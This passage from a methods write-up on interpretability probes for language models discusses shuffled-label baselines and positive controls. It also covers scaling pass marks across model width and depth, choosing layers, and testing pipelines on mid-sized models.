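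The formula for chance gives only a lower limit. When activations vary mainly in a few directions, even a probe trained on shuffled labels can partly align with the real concept. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found only 9 to 15 effective dimensions at the last token of chat prompts in four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Suppose two classes lie 2.5 standard deviations apart in a nine-dimensional space with equal noise in every direction. A random direction then typically has a cosine of about 1/3 with the concept, which gives an AUROC of 0.72, or 0.28 if it points the wrong way. The shuffled-label scores show the actual spread, and the pass mark should lie above the highest of them.

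In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the narrow channel made one of Reblitz-Richardson's measurements useless. The test measured how much of a direction lies within a subspace of moral concepts. The positive controls, directions known to belong there, scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of random directions (0.557). A low score for any other direction would have looked like evidence that it was unrelated to morality. Under Reblitz-Richardson's rule, a positive control below the chance level invalidates the measurement at that token and is not evidence about the concept.

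Li and Kim based their 5-point margin on probes at a token where no signal could exist. The margin was probably harder to pass than their significance test, because with 100 refits for the real labels and 100 for the shuffled ones, even a tiny difference would be significant.

Some controls need an upper limit as well as a lower one. Reblitz-Richardson summed the contributions of all the parts of OLMo-3 to a refusal direction and divided by the true total, which should give 1. The result was 3.05 because the code left out a step: OLMo-3 normalises each part's output before adding it to the residual stream. The result still passed, because the original rule only required at least 0.90. Including the normalisation gave 0.9999, and the rule became 0.90 to 1.10. An AUROC of 0.99 for truth on Llama-3.2-1B should also raise suspicion, given a published score of 0.59. The likely causes would be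 test texts in the training set or a surface clue like the full stops in AdvBench.

A calculation beforehand can also show that a test isn't worth running. Before the main experiment, Agarwal set 0.05 AUROC as the smallest difference that PoolBench would treat as detectable with 700 training examples per class. The best pooling rule beat the last token by 0.016 on average, well below that threshold. Reblitz-Richardson used saved results to show that no feasible number of extra prompts would settle one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, because the model already refused nearly every prompt and the measure was near its limit.

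### Adjusting for width and depth

A pass mark set on a small model can be wrong for a large one even if the concept is equally distinct in both. In the formula for the mass-mean probe, the loss from estimation error depends on d/n, where d is the model's width and n is the number of training examples per class. Moving from Qwen2.5-0.5B (width 896) to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 (width 8,192) therefore takes about nine times as many training examples to keep the expected score the same.

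Suppose the small model reaches an AUROC of 0.96 with 1,000 training examples per class. The formula predicts 0.86 for the large model with the same number of examples, so a pass mark of 0.93 would fail working code. With 9,100 examples per class, it predicts 0.96 again. The real drop is probably smaller than predicted, because real noise doesn't fill every direction equally. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to only 100 prompts per class and still got 0.98 to 0.99 on models of up to 9 billion parameters. If the extra examples aren't available, the researcher can lower the mark according to how steeply the large model's score is still rising with sample size. The shuffled-label scores also need recalculating, since a different width can change how narrow the activations are.

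Layer numbers don't carry over either. The usual conversion keeps the relative depth, so layer 14 of 24 becomes layer 47 of 80. That is a reasonable layer to start with, but testing others is worthwhile because the best relative depth can differ between models. Agarwal tried three layers in each of three models of similar size. The best was the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B, roughly two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-9B, and about halfway through Mistral-7B. Mishra and colleagues' probe, which predicts whether irrelevant details will disturb a model's confidence in a physics answer, did best at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

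Comparing models at equal depth can mislead in causal tests as well, by exaggerating their differences when one model's answer is already fixed at that layer. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly adding and removing harmful content changed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. At layer 16, where Llama's answer was already fixed, the asymmetry was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo, a gap of about 1.0. At layer 12, before either model's answer was fixed, the values were −0.28 and −0.54, a gap of 0.26.

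Searching every layer again takes little compute because one forward pass produces the activations for all of them. If the code saves one token's activations per text, 2,000 texts at 80 layers and a width of 8,192 take up about 2.6 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. The search should use validation data. Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well it scored with plain averaging, the simplest pooling rule, so that the choice would not favour the rule that scored best.

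### What carries over, and the case for a mid-sized model

Passing these controls on a small model is good evidence that the code reads the right tokens and layers, pairs them with the right labels and computes directions correctly. It is not evidence that a concept will be cleaner in the large model, as the mixed grammaticality scores of the two Llama models showed, or that it will be steerable, as Xun's results showed. Billa's logit-lens screen is a better guide to which concepts will be steerable, but it hasn't been tested with screening models below 1.5 billion parameters.

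Some faults also appear only in particular model families, so a pipeline that passed every control on GPT-2 could still fail on another family. The digit problem affected Mistral, and the threefold overshoot affects models that normalise like OLMo-3. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, a single entry of the activation held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the largest in OLMo-3 held 1.4%. A test that compares directions with random ones drawn from the same distribution worked on OLMo-3 but failed on Qwen, where the random directions scored up to 0.92 out of 1.

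Hard concepts become usable controls at 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is the best argument for skipping the smallest models and testing on one of that size from the target's own family. Truth probes score 0.96 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so sound code might pass a mark of 0.90 about 95% of the time. Using the earlier numbers, a failure would then raise the probability of a fault from 0.3 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 for the one-billion-parameter model. The computing requirements are also moderate. Eight billion parameters take about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and Billa ran every experiment, including those on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The steering analysis took about two hours per model.

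However, most bugs have nothing to do with model size, and a researcher who runs the code fifty times a day will find them sooner on a model that runs in seconds. The exact tests work equally well at any size. A researcher working towards a 70-billion-parameter Llama could sensibly debug on Llama-3.2-1B with the exact tests and harmful requests, then test truth once on Llama-3.1-8B. The move to 70 billion parameters still brings new risks, such as splitting the weights across several accelerators or storing them at lower precision. Repeating the exact tests on the large model with a handful of prompts would cover both.
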